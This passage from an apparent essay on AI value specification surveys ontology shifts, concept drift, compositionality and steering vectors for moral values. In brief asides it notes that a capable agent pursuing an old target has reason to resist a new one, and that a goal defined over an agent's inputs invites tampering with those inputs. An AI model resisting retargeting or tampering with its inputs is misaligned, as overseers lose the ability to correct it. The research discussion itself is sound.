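De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It requires the agent to keep the same sensors and actions. It also preserves the structure of the old model, even if that structure wasn't what people cared about. For example, an eighteenth-century altruist might ask whether animals have souls because he is deciding whether to eat meat. A faithful translation of "soul" might match nothing in modern biology, which would lead him to conclude that animals don't matter. He needs to know whether they can suffer, but he may not yet have connected that to his question about souls.

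### Values that live in a human model

John Wentworth calls a more general version of this the pointers problem. People mostly value things in their own models of the world that they don't observe directly, such as a friend's happiness or a landlord's trust. To give an AI such a goal, an engineer has to point to the corresponding variable in the AI's model, but the model may not have one, however well it predicts what she can observe.

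Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when the features that used to define a concept no longer occur together. This happened to the concept of death. For most of history, a person who stopped breathing soon lost both heartbeat and consciousness, so it didn't matter much which of these "dead" referred to. Mechanical ventilators allowed the heart to keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. Doctors and legislators then had to decide whether such a patient was dead, and they couldn't settle the question by looking at earlier deaths.

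The measured drift is only indirect evidence on this question. Tsatsos's probes show that a concept can remain readable after retraining, but people could label the test prompts both before and after. A probe for "dead" could keep an AUC of 1.0 on every patient from before 1900 and still be no help in deciding whether a patient on a ventilator is dead. The results on persona vectors are more relevant, because a language model learns most of what it knows during initial training, and some trait directions remain usable through almost all of it. That is some reason to think that concepts develop gradually and aren't replaced wholesale. However, the model was learning from human writing, and an AI that develops its own physics or psychology would not have that help.

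### Ways to keep the target

The most direct response is to find the concept again as training proceeds, as Wentworth recommends for retargeting the search. This looks practical for ordinary drift. An engineer can refit a probe, or learn a map from the old model's activations to the new model's and use it to transfer the concept's direction. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) tried such a map on vectors that change the language a model replies in. The transferred vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others, so the engineer would have to check each concept separately.

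The engineer could also try to stop the concept from drifting. *From Weights to Features* (2026) penalises changes in a model's SAE features from their original values while it learns new tasks. Reading the concept from a frozen copy, as Prasad and colleagues do, is stricter. But if the concept of carbon is frozen before the model learns about neutrons, it will not reflect that knowledge. These methods preserve the concept's answers in old cases, but the engineer still has to supply answers for new ones. She may have little time to do so, because a capable agent that already pursues the old target has a reason to resist a new one.

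Another approach is to define the target by things that any better theory must explain. Every successor to classical physics has to explain why thermometers read what they do, so a goal about temperature should survive. The natural latents theorem would help here if the old and new models agree about the relevant observations. De Blanc considers the extreme case, in which the goal refers only to the agent's own inputs. Such a goal never loses its meaning, but the agent can satisfy it by tampering with the inputs, which its makers didn't want. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) tries to avoid this by defining utility over the agent's learned model of the environment, and acknowledges that this definition requires some assumptions about the environment.

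This approach works better for diamond than for deception. Any future chemistry will have to explain diamond's hardness and how it bends light. Deception is usually defined as causing a false belief. A future psychology will have to explain what the landlord says and does after he reads the tenant's message, but it might do so without anything that closely matches "belief".

The system could instead ask people when a concept becomes ambiguous. For example, an engineer could train several readouts that all fit her labelled examples and have the system consult her whenever their outputs differ. In the rent dispute, one readout for the other party might track the person the message names, another whoever reads it, and a third whoever acts on it. All three pick out the landlord as long as he answers his own messages. Once he hands that job to an AI, their outputs differ, and the engineer can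 say whom the rule should protect.

I think this is the most promising of the replies for a system that people still supervise, because it leaves the new case for them to decide instead of treating the answer as a fact to recover. But the system will only ask if at least one of its readouts picks up the difference, and it has to describe the new situation in terms she can understand. It might predict her answers to save time, but those predictions have been checked only in cases where somebody could ask her. The engineer also has to choose how much disagreement should trigger a question. If that cut-off drifts in retraining, as Tsatsos's did, the system may stop asking just when it has learned something new.

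## Do learned concepts combine predictably?

The rule about third parties also works only if its concepts combine correctly, including in combinations that were rare in training. Researchers have long disputed whether neural networks can do this. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John", because the same rule builds both thoughts from the same parts. They called this property systematicity. A program that manipulates symbols works this way, but a neural network doesn't have to, because it could have a unit that is active for "John loves Mary" and none for the reverse. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could imitate a symbol system, but argued that the symbol system would then explain the systematicity.

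Critics reply that people also often depart from ideal compositional reasoning, as *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) notes. Regardless of how human thought works, an engineer needs to know whether the network she is using distinguishes a tenant deceiving his landlord from a landlord deceiving his tenant.

### Binding parts to roles

A sum of the vectors for "John", "loves" and "Mary" has the same flaw as Buridan's proposal, because it ignores order. In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed a solution, which is to give each role a vector as well. The network binds a word to its role by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other (their tensor product, written ⊗), and then adds the results:

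"John loves Mary" = John ⊗ lover + Mary ⊗ beloved

Let John and the role of lover both be (1, 0), and let Mary and the role of beloved both be (0, 1). Each binding then has four numbers, which stand for John as lover, John as beloved, Mary as lover and Mary as beloved. "John loves Mary" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and "Mary loves John" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). A simple probe can detect who loves whom, and could detect "tenant as deceiver" in the same way.

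This method produces large vectors. If each word is a vector of 1,000 numbers and each role is a vector of 10, the combined vector has 10,000 numbers, and putting one sentence inside another multiplies the size again. The role vectors also have to be nearly perpendicular. If the two roles in "John loves Mary" have a cosine of 0.6, looking up the lover returns John's vector plus 0.6 times Mary's.

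Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts aren't separately present in the combined vector, so they can't explain how the network processes it. Smolensky's construction still shows that vectors can carry this structure. Whether trained networks use anything like it has to be tested, and most of the tests below check only for something simpler.

### Compounds and sentences

Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, tested how well the vectors for two words predict the vector for their compound, such as "bookstore". They used 8,956 English compounds and four embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. If u and v are the vectors for the two words, simple addition predicts u + v. Ridge regression learns two matrices, A and B, from examples and predicts Au + Bv. They also tried a weighted sum of u and v, their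 number-by-number product, a stretch of one vector towards the other, and a small neural network.

| Embedding model | Addition: cosine with the true vector | Ridge regression | Multiplication | Addition: separation from random pairs (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.922 | −0.038 | 0.824 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.914 | −0.042 | 0.829 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.609 | 0.767 | 0.001 | 0.819 |
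| BERT | 0.891 | 0.932 | −0.610 | 0.289 |

Ridge regression did best, and addition was close behind. In BERT, the oldest model, addition has a high cosine but poor separation, because even unrelated compounds have similar vectors. Multiplying activation vectors failed, but this doesn't count against the formula for the third-party rule, which multiplies two readouts.

Addition has obvious limits here. It gives "houseboat" and "boathouse" the same vector, and no general rule will discover that a dumbbell isn't a bell. (Even a transparent phrase such as "pet fish" has a typical example that isn't typical of either word.)

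The results were about as good for 10,000 invented compounds such as "zoodough". This doesn't show that compositionality comes from the models' architecture and not from their training, as Nagar and colleagues conclude, because the models had still been trained on ordinary language. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) test this more directly, using sentences, in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*. In an untrained BERT model, correct concept labels predicted the sentence vectors barely better than shuffled labels did, with cosines of 0.9884 and 0.9882. After 20,000 training steps the gap was much wider, with cosines of 0.879 and 0.772. So the additive structure in these sentence vectors seems to come from training.

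Their main experiment used 2,458 sentences labelled with concepts from a list of 47. For example, a request for an adventure film at a particular cinema in Newark has the labels location, theatre name and genre. They averaged the vectors of all sentences with the same labels, which gave one average vector for each of 90 label combinations. They then left out one combination at a time, estimated a vector for each concept from the remaining combinations, and added the relevant concept vectors to predict the missing average. For the embedding model SBERT, the predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.776 with the true averages, and the right combination was among the five nearest to the prediction 59% of the time. With shuffled labels, these figures were 0.487 and 4%. An OpenAI embedding model had the right combination among the five nearest 57% of the time, and Llama 2 did 52% of the time.

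That is good evidence of additive structure, but the prediction still missed the nearest five in over 40% of cases. Averaging also removes differences between sentences with the same labels. The labels list only which concepts are present, so the test can't detect whether the model keeps track of who is deceiving whom.

The combining rule can also differ between models. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) added the vectors of two word pieces, such as "li" and "mit", applied a single rotation fitted on other words, and checked whether the result was closest to the vector for "limit". Addition beat multiplication and subtraction in all six models. It worked well into the later layers of Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, but weakened towards the last layers of Falcon and Qwen2.5. In two Llama models it worked only moderately at the first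 layer and then failed almost immediately, unless the model had processed both pieces together. An additive rule verified in Gemma may therefore fail in Llama.

### Do models take the intermediate step?

A model can also combine concepts by applying one function after another. To give the birth year of a book's author, it can first find the author, f(x), and then the author's birth year, g(f(x)). Khandelwal and Pavlick selected cases where a model answered each step correctly and counted how often it failed the combined question. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model failed in 20% to 100% of these cases, depending on the task. On four of the tasks, the failure rate was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, 39% for the largest, 49% for GPT-4o, and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. More recent models may well do better.

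To see how the 3-billion-parameter model reached its correct answers, they then translated the activations at each layer into the model's vocabulary and checked whether the intermediate answer appeared. The English opposite usually appeared when the task was to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, but the director's name almost never appeared when the task was to give the birth year of a film's director.

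The model tended to skip the intermediate step when a single shift could move the input's vector close to the answer's. Across tasks, how close the shift came accounted for 65% of the variation in how strongly the intermediate answer appeared. Whether the intermediate answer appeared was only weakly related to accuracy (22%).

The method can miss intermediate answers that the model stores in another form, although other methods gave similar results. If the finding holds for moral judgements, it is a problem for value specification. A model might judge a letter acceptable without computing whether it is deceptive, and correcting the model's representation of deception would then not change the judgement.

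### Concepts inside other concepts

A rule against deception should also cover the narrower concepts within it, such as lies and misleading omissions. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied simpler hierarchies, such as Osaka within Japan within Eastern Asia. For each level, they fitted a linear map from the activation of a member to the activation of its category, and inverted it to get a direction for each category. They then tested these directions on branches they hadn't used for fitting, such as Asia and Africa after fitting on Europe, the Americas and Oceania.

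In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right category 52% of the time for research topics and 93% for organisations. To test whether the model uses these directions, Sakata and colleagues subtracted one category's direction and added another's, for example to make the model treat Paris as part of Germany. The new category became more probable than the old one in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the subject. The gap between identifying categories and swapping them was wider in Qwen3 14B. For organisms, the directions identified the right category 80% of the time, but the swap worked only 12% of the time.

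The hierarchy was concentrated in 150 to 250 of several thousand dimensions, and the dimensions differed between subjects. A map fitted on one subject often still identified categories in another, but steering with it worked much less well, and almost never worked for some pairs of subjects. An engineer who learns how a model represents Osaka as part of Japan therefore can't assume that steering along the same directions will make the model treat a misleading omission as deception.

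### What overlap does to AND, OR and NOT

Suppose a is the direction for deception and b is the direction for a third party, both of length 1. An engineer takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and counts the concept as present if the result is above 0.5. If only the third party is present, the activation is b, so the result for deception is a · b, the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A cosine of 0.1 is correctly below the cut-off, but a cosine of 0.6 is above it, so she wrongly concludes that deception is present.

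| What is present | Readings for deception and third party, cosine 0.1 | Readings, cosine 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Deception only | 1 and 0.1 | 1 and 0.6 |
| Third party only | 0.1 and 1 | 0.6 and 1 |
| Both | 1.1 and 1.1 | 1.6 and 1.6 |

At a cosine of 0.1, "deception AND third party" is true only in the last row, and "deception OR third party" is true in the last three, as they should be. At 0.6, both readings pass the cut-off in each of the last three rows, so AND gives the same results as OR. "NOT deception" also fails, because it is false for an honest letter to the landlord.

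The formula for the tenant's letter has the same problem. An honest request with u = 0.7 now gets d = 0.6 and t = 1, so its value is 0.7 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.28. Refusing to write anything, with u = 0.3 and no third party, would score higher.

Raising the cut-off to 0.8 would fix the table, but only if concepts are always fully present or absent. A third party represented at twice the usual strength would still give a deception reading of 1.2. A better correction is to remove from a the part that lies along b:

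a′ = a − 0.6b, with length √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8

This new readout gives 0 when only the third party is present and 0.64 when only deception is, so dividing by 0.64 restores the right scale. The corrected readout has 1.25 times as much random noise as the original. At a cosine of 0.1, the remaining length is 0.995 and the correction adds almost no noise, but at 0.95 the length is 0.31 and the noise more than triples.

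NOT becomes ambiguous when the engineer changes the activation instead of reading it. Suppose the activation is a, and she wants to make sure no third party is represented. Removing the component along b lowers the original deception reading from 1 to 0.64. Subtracting a whole unit of b lowers it to 0.4, which is below the cut-off, so the readout no longer detects the deception even though it is still there. Steering with two vectors at once can have similar side effects.

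### Predicting which combinations will fail

The engineer can correct her own readouts, but she doesn't control how the network's later layers read the same overlapping directions. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the overlap predicts the model's own mistakes.

Superposition need not lose information when few features are active at a time, but the guarantee of exact recovery assumes that there is no noise. Lu and colleagues argue that real models store features with some loss, and that the errors grow when the active features point in similar directions. They measure this with compositional interference:

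CI = max over i of (1/n) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, summing over all j other than i

Here a₁ to aₙ are the directions relevant to a combination. The formula adds up each direction's overlap with the others, takes the largest total and divides it by n. In the example above, CI is 0.05 when the cosine is 0.1 and 0.3 when it is 0.6. Adding a third concept perpendicular to both lowers the 0.3 to 0.2, although the first two still interfere just as much. Scores for combinations of different sizes therefore aren't strictly comparable. The calculation only needs examples of each concept on its own, so an engineer could use it on a combination nobody has tried.

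Their first experiment used SCAN, an artificial language in which a model has to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They trained small models of four widths on between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands, always with a total of 100,000 training examples. At 4% coverage, the narrowest model got 17% of the test commands right and the widest got 79%. At 80% coverage, those two widths got 96% and 99.9%. Almost every model that still made a reasonable number of mistakes was more likely to fail on commands with higher CI.

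The next test used two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, and included only cases where the model could answer both steps. CI compares the activations for the two separate questions. For multilingual recall, CI compares the activation for a fact asked in English with a set of directions typical of another language, to predict whether the model will know the fact in that language.

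The table gives each correlation between CI and a correct answer. The ranking score (PR-AUC) measures how well CI ranks failures above successes. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores the model's failure rate.

| Task and model | Correlation with a correct answer | Ranking score | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, width 12, 4% coverage | −0.283 | 0.459 | 0.297 |
| SCAN, width 8, 16% coverage | −0.075 | 0.257 | 0.234 |
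| Two-step questions, Llama-3.2-3B | −0.210 | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| Two-step questions, OLMo-7B | −0.146 | 0.836 | 0.786 |
| Two-step questions, Qwen2.5-14B | −0.207 | 0.699 | 0.603 |
| Facts in Dutch, Llama-3.2-3B | −0.288 | 0.419 | 0.219 |
| Facts in Chinese, Llama-3.2-3B | −0.081 | 0.650 | 0.587 |

The pattern is consistent, but the effects are small. A correlation of −0.21 means that CI accounts for about 4% of the variation in which questions the model gets right. Lu and colleagues also report correlations above 0.85 in size for two-step questions, but they calculated those from averages over bins of questions, which removes most of the variation between individual questions. In multilingual recall, CI beat a random ranking in all ten languages for Llama-3.2-3B and in 19 of 20 further combinations of model and language. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B, perhaps because that model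 learned many facts directly in Chinese. Predictions for whole topics were less reliable, reaching significance in only five of the ten languages.

Lu and colleagues tested several other explanations. In SCAN, the relationship generally held among commands with the same number of concepts, and CI predicted errors better than the concepts' frequency or co-occurrence in 11 of 13 settings. They also trained models on identical data from different random seeds and kept 75 that still made some errors. When all 75 models' CI scores were ranked from worst to best at predicting one model's errors, that model's own scores came 42nd on average, compared with 38th by chance. So each model's geometry adds only a little information beyond the training data.

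The results for two-step questions also depend on subtracting averages. Activations cluster by type of question, and Lu and colleagues subtract each cluster's average before they measure any angles. Without this step, the correlation for Llama-3.2-3B changes from −0.210 to +0.178. They attribute the change to the clusters' different failure rates, which hide the trend within each cluster. This explanation is reasonable, but an engineer would have to choose the clusters well before she could trust the score.

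This evidence is all correlational, since Lu and colleagues did not move two directions apart to see whether the errors stopped. Concepts with related meanings may lie close together and also be easy to confuse for some other reason. For now, I would use CI to decide what to test first. If deception lies closer to "persuasion" than to "third party", the engineer should test persuasive letters first, but a low score wouldn't show that a combination is safe.

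### Equal outputs, different organisation

A model that handles every tested combination correctly may still lack reusable concepts. Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, hypothesise that training a network towards a fixed objective tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network stores what should be one piece of information as several disconnected copies, and entangled if changing one behaviour affects others that should be independent.

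Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network draws each picture by turning pixel coordinates into colours. Researchers can therefore display every hidden unit as an image of its activity over all possible inputs, which nobody can do for a language model. The team used gradient descent, the standard training method, to make other networks draw the same pictures. According to *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), the network that people bred to draw a butterfly has a well-organised internal picture of it, while the hidden units of the trained copy show irregular patterns that don't reflect the butterfly's symmetry or main parts. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that altering a single weight in a bred network tends to change the picture in a meaningful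 way, whereas in the trained copies the changes are incoherent.

These networks are tiny and each draws only one picture, so the result doesn't show that language models are organised this badly. A language model has to handle millions of different texts, which may lead it to reuse concepts, and the additive structure described earlier suggests that it reuses some. Gradient descent may not be the only cause of the poor organisation. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds compositional solutions in small networks, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns.

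Choosing pictures without a fixed target may not be enough to produce neatly separated concepts. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rerun of Picbreeder in which AI models chose the pictures instead of people. When the researchers altered weights in a network that drew a skull, the result usually still looked like a skull, but no weight controlled a separate feature such as the mouth opening. The network was therefore better organised than the ones trained by gradient descent but less well organised than the human-bred ones.

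The result still shows that correct outputs don't guarantee well-organised concepts. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes a causal version of this point, that two representations can match on all the observed data but differ once somebody intervenes on them. To check for this, an engineer could alter the model's representation of deception and see whether its judgements of letters, contracts and spoken promises all change together. If only the judgements of letters change, she has probably found only part of the concept.

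## Can representations of moral and evaluative concepts be combined?

Most of the tests so far used concepts such as cities, weekdays and compound words, where everyone agrees on the right answer. A value specification needs concepts such as honesty, harm and fairness, and evidence about these can show three things. A concept is decodable if a probe can read it off the activations. It is causally used if changing its representation changes behaviour in the expected way. It governs the model's choices if, without steering, the model picks one option over another because of that concept. Suppose a model drafts the tenant's letter to his landlord. A probe might detect deception in the draft, and adding the deception direction might make the next draft more deceptive. Neither result shows that the model would reject a draft because it was deceptive.

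### Locating moral concepts

In psychology, Moral Foundations Theory divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added in some versions. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the first five in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They collected about 200 short scenarios for each foundation and a control set about breaches of social convention. They defined each foundation's direction as the difference between the mean representations of its scenarios and of a contrasting set. They then measured how far along these directions Reddit posts lay, using posts that people had labelled by foundation.

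Every foundation was decodable in all seven base models. At the best layer, labelled posts differed from the control by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. If the scores in both groups are bell-shaped and equally spread out, a random labelled post would score higher than a random control about 55% to 69% of the time. The models therefore learn something about these foundations just by predicting text, but the directions poorly separate labelled posts from controls in everyday writing.

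Yu and colleagues also steered the models along each direction and gave them a standard moral foundations questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score changed roughly in proportion to the steering strength. This is good evidence that steering causally affects questionnaire answers. But a questionnaire only measures a model's stated principles, and earlier work that they cite found gaps between those principles and models' judgements of particular cases.

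Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, came closer to testing choices. They used the ten basic human values in Schwartz's theory, which include benevolence, power and security. They collected replies to 26,334 real user queries, had a language model classify whether each reply expressed a given value, and took the difference in mean activations between replies that did and did not express it. They did this separately for ordinary replies and for replies to an instruction to prioritise the value, which gave two vectors per value. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering with the first kind of vector raised scores on an English questionnaire with a six-point scale by an average of 1.86 points, and steering with the second raised them by 2.44. The same vectors also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean.

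They then tried the vectors on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games with many moral choices. The power vector increased power-seeking and ethical violations, and the benevolence vector reduced both. So value directions can change what a model chooses to do. It's less clear that the model relies on them for its ordinary choices, since steering strongly along a direction may produce behaviour that normally arises through a different mechanism. To test that, researchers would need to remove the benevolence direction and check whether the model's choices change where benevolence matters and stay the same elsewhere.

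### Do the relations between values match human ones?

Schwartz's theory also predicts how values relate. It arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested this with a version that has 20 values, each 18 degrees from the next. The predicted similarity of two values k steps apart is

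cos(k × 18°)

which is 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. They made a steering vector for each value, subtracted the average of all 20, and compared the cosines of all 190 pairs with the prediction. The table gives the rank correlations for Qwen3.5-9B.

| How the vectors were made | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference in SAE features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Mean difference in activations | 0.46 | 0.24 |
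| Training to produce preferred answers (BiPO) | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Training to raise the probability of chosen answers (OPT) | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| No steering, raw activations only | 0.22 | 0.13 |

The trained vectors steered their target values about as well as the others did, so successful steering doesn't show that a vector has captured how a value relates to other values. Even the best correlation, 0.51, accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in ranks. The reported p-values are also too low, because they match those from a test that treats the 190 pairs as independent even though they come from only 20 vectors. Arguments in the data often express several values, so neighbouring values may look similar because they share texts. When Abootorabi and colleagues used mostly single-value examples, the correlations fell, but the gap between the two kinds of method remained.

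Every method that had shown a match showed a weaker one after instruction tuning. This is a drawback because the assistants people use are instruction-tuned.

Evidence about the moral foundations is less clear. The theory separates care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, from loyalty, authority and sanctity, which hold groups together. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a probe for each of the six in small open models and found no sign of this grouping. Care and sanctity, which belong to different groups, were the most consistent pair. But there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so the test could not have given a p-value below 0.10. Using a revised list of foundations, Abootorabi and colleagues did find that mean-difference vectors were slightly more similar within the two groups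 than between them.

### Learning values from human-like similarities

Matching human relations between concepts could help an agent generalize moral judgments. If it learns that one action is wrong, it should expect similar actions to be wrong too, and this works better if it judges similarity as people do. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay for a taxi ride. People rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including honesty, fairness and morality. Other people judged the similarity of all 1,225 pairs of actions.

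The agents played a multi-armed bandit, a task in which a learner repeatedly picks one option and sees only that option's reward. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent chose from ten actions and received the average human rating of its choice, plus a little noise. It estimated each action's rating from the ratings of similar actions, using fixed similarities from a language model. During this phase it could use only 25 of the 50 actions. It then had to choose among the other 25 without further learning.

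Wynn and colleagues work out how a mismatch in similarity causes errors. If an agent has rated two actions at y₀ and y₁, relative to neutral, and a new action is equally similar to both, its prediction is

ŷ = c_new × (y₀ + y₁) / (σ² + c_old)

where c_new is the similarity between the new action and each old one, c_old is the similarity between the two old ones, and σ² is an action's similarity to itself. Suppose the old actions are two lies, each rated 40 points below neutral, with c_old = 0.6 and σ² = 1. The new action is a misleading omission. An agent that gives it a similarity of 0.8 predicts −40, while one that gives it 0.2 predicts only −10.

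Wynn and colleagues used similarities from 20 language models. The models' similarities had rank correlations with human similarities ranging from 0.06 to 0.40. The next table shows how the closeness of this match to human similarities correlated with the agents' results. A good result is a positive correlation in the first column and a negative correlation in the other two.

| Scale | Average rating, new actions | Bad actions, new actions | Bad actions while learning |
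|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | −0.69 | 0.14 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | −0.56 | 0.13 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | −0.29 | −0.12 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | −0.34 | −0.18 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | 0.22 | −0.17 |

More human-like similarities helped with new actions on every scale except difficulty, perhaps because what is difficult varies from person to person. The evidence on safe exploration is mixed. On four scales, including morality and compassion, agents with more human-like similarities took more bad actions (those rated below 50) while learning. Wynn and colleagues found that most of these actions were rated only slightly below 50 and that the same agents took far fewer severely bad actions.

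The evidence that human-like agents learn faster comes from simulations. Agents needed fewer steps when their similarities were closer to the true ones. But the true similarities came directly from the moral scores the agents had to learn, which gave them a large hint. The experiments with human ratings fixed the number of steps, so they didn't measure speed in the same way.

Better language models might produce more human-like similarities and, for some other reason, better results. To check, Wynn and colleagues gradually moved each model's similarities towards the human ones, and the results improved. When they used similarities based only on description length, agents learning about honesty averaged 48 on new actions, compared with 72 for agents using human similarities. When nine chat models chose actions directly, they made so few bad choices that their match with human similarities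 was barely correlated with their average rating (0.10).

A bandit task leaves out much of what makes values hard to specify. Choices don't affect what happens later. People rate the whole action on one scale, so the agent never has to weigh honesty against compassion. The ratings are averages over American raters, and the agent can't influence them. The researchers built the agent to rely on the similarities for every choice, so its behavior doesn't show that the language models they came from use them in the same way.

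### When two moral concepts conflict

The bandit leaves out conflicts between values, which Reblitz-Richardson studied using 300 short dilemmas. In one, a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain, which sets care against authority. There were 20 dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of foundations, and a probe learned to separate each set from matched neutral sentences. If the model represented a dilemma as a weighted sum of its two foundations, the probe's direction would lie in the plane that the two foundation directions span. The test measures the share S of its squared length that does:

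S = ‖part of the dilemma direction in the plane‖²

At each pair's best layer, the plane built from the pair's two foundations accounted for an average of 11.8% of the dilemma direction, compared with 4.4% for planes built from two unrelated foundations and about 0.1% for random directions. So the right foundations do contribute, usually in roughly equal amounts, but most of the dilemma direction is unaccounted for.

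Reblitz-Richardson interprets the other 88% as structure specific to the conflict. Some of it is probably noise, because each probe had only 32 training texts for 2,049 adjustable numbers, and noise pulls the direction out of the plane. Either way, an engineer couldn't reconstruct these dilemma directions from the foundation directions. Each probe also learned only to distinguish a dilemma from neutral text, so it doesn't show which consideration the model gives more weight.

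The foundation directions also overlap. The average cosine between them is about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic. The overlap could reflect a shared sense that something is moral, or merely that it is emotionally charged. If readings add and the cut-off is 0.5, as before, one other foundation would add 0.26 to the fairness reading, which is below the cut-off, but two would add 0.52. A text about loyalty and authority could therefore register as being about fairness.

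### How reliable is a single vector?

Before combining vectors, an engineer needs to know how well each one works alone. AxBench (Wu et al., 2025) compared steering methods on hundreds of concepts in two Gemma 2 models. It scored replies on whether they showed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently, so a method couldn't do well by repeating a keyword. Asking for the concept in a prompt worked better than every steering method. Mean-difference vectors were among the best at detecting concepts but much weaker at steering, and SAE features were not competitive at either. RePS, a later training method from the same group, narrowed the gap with prompting but did not close it.

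Most of the AxBench concepts came from SAE features and were not moral, so the results may differ for values. Abootorabi and colleagues, for example, found that SAE-based vectors matched Schwartz's circle best. Still, AxBench provides another example of concepts that are easy to decode but hard to control. Its results also suggest that a prompt is the better first step when the only goal is more honest replies today. But a prompt can't replace an internal specification, because the model still has to interpret the prompt.

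Stronger steering also damages other abilities. In Han and colleagues' experiments, questionnaire scores rose with steering strength while scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell. They chose the highest strength that lowered MMLU scores by less than five points. Yu and colleagues found that models kept their capabilities as long as the steering ratio, the size of the push relative to the activation, stayed within 0.20. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) instead adjusts the strength for each word-piece to keep the text fluent.

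A limit on total strength also restricts how many values an engineer can steer at once. If n vectors are perpendicular and equally strong, their sum is √n times as long as each one. To keep the total at 0.20, two vectors would have to drop to 0.14 each and five to 0.09. If effects are proportional to strength, each of the five vectors would have less than half the effect it would have alone.

### Adding several vectors

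Vectors for related values aren't perpendicular, so steering one value also moves others. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each of the 20 values and measured how much more or less often the model chose answers expressing each of the other 19. Because some vectors have strong effects overall and some values are easy to raise, they subtracted the average effect of each steering vector and the average change in each measured value. With mean-difference vectors, values that the theory treats as compatible tended to rise and those it treats as opposing tended to fall. With trained vectors, the side effects had little relation to the theory. *Value Portrait* (2025) reports a pattern similar to the mean-difference result in GPT-4o, whose activations outsiders can't edit. Steering it towards power raised its score for achievement, a compatible value, by 0.49 and lowered its score for universalism,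 an opposing value, by 1.10.

Abootorabi and colleagues count this pattern as a success because people's values are linked in the same way, but it makes setting each value separately harder. If the vectors fitted Schwartz's circle perfectly, all 20 would lie in one plane, and any weighted sum of them would reduce to one direction on the circle and a strength. Adding two opposite values in equal amounts would give zero, so an engineer couldn't ask for a lot of both at once. The real vectors fit the circle only loosely, which leaves some room for separate control.

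Direct tests of steering several behaviours at once are less common. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues found that merging the vectors for several behaviours into one largely failed, but adding each vector at a different place in the model was more promising. Nguyen and colleagues' 2025 method, MAT-Steer, trains the vectors for different attributes to be perpendicular and learns when to apply each one. It outperformed earlier steering methods on attributes such as truthfulness and bias.

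Making vectors perpendicular can remove something useful. Han and colleagues had two vectors for each value, one from ordinary replies and one from prompted replies. When they removed the part of the ordinary vector that overlapped with the prompted one, the ordinary vector's effect on the English questionnaire fell from 1.86 points to 0.23. The overlap therefore accounted for most of the effect, which makes sense for two versions of the same value. Different values may also share something important. Care and fairness, for example, may overlap partly because both concern how people treat each other.

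Value vectors can also share parts that are unwanted. Han and colleagues subtracted each value's ordinary vector from the one made from prompted replies, and the ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.476. Steering along their average also made the model better at following instructions unrelated to values, such as which grammatical gender to use in a translation. So vectors made from prompted replies contain some general tendency to follow the prompt, which accumulates when an engineer adds several of them. Ten differences of length 1 would have a sum of length 3.2 if they were perpendicular, but at this average cosine the sum has length 7.3.

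### Do values occupy few dimensions?

If a few numbers capture most of what people value, an engineer might not need to combine many separate concepts. The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that alignment may be feasible only if this is true. It relies on a formula by Abbeel and Ng for the number m of demonstrations from which a system can learn a person's rewards:

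m ≥ 2k / [ε(1 − γ)]² × ln(2k/δ)

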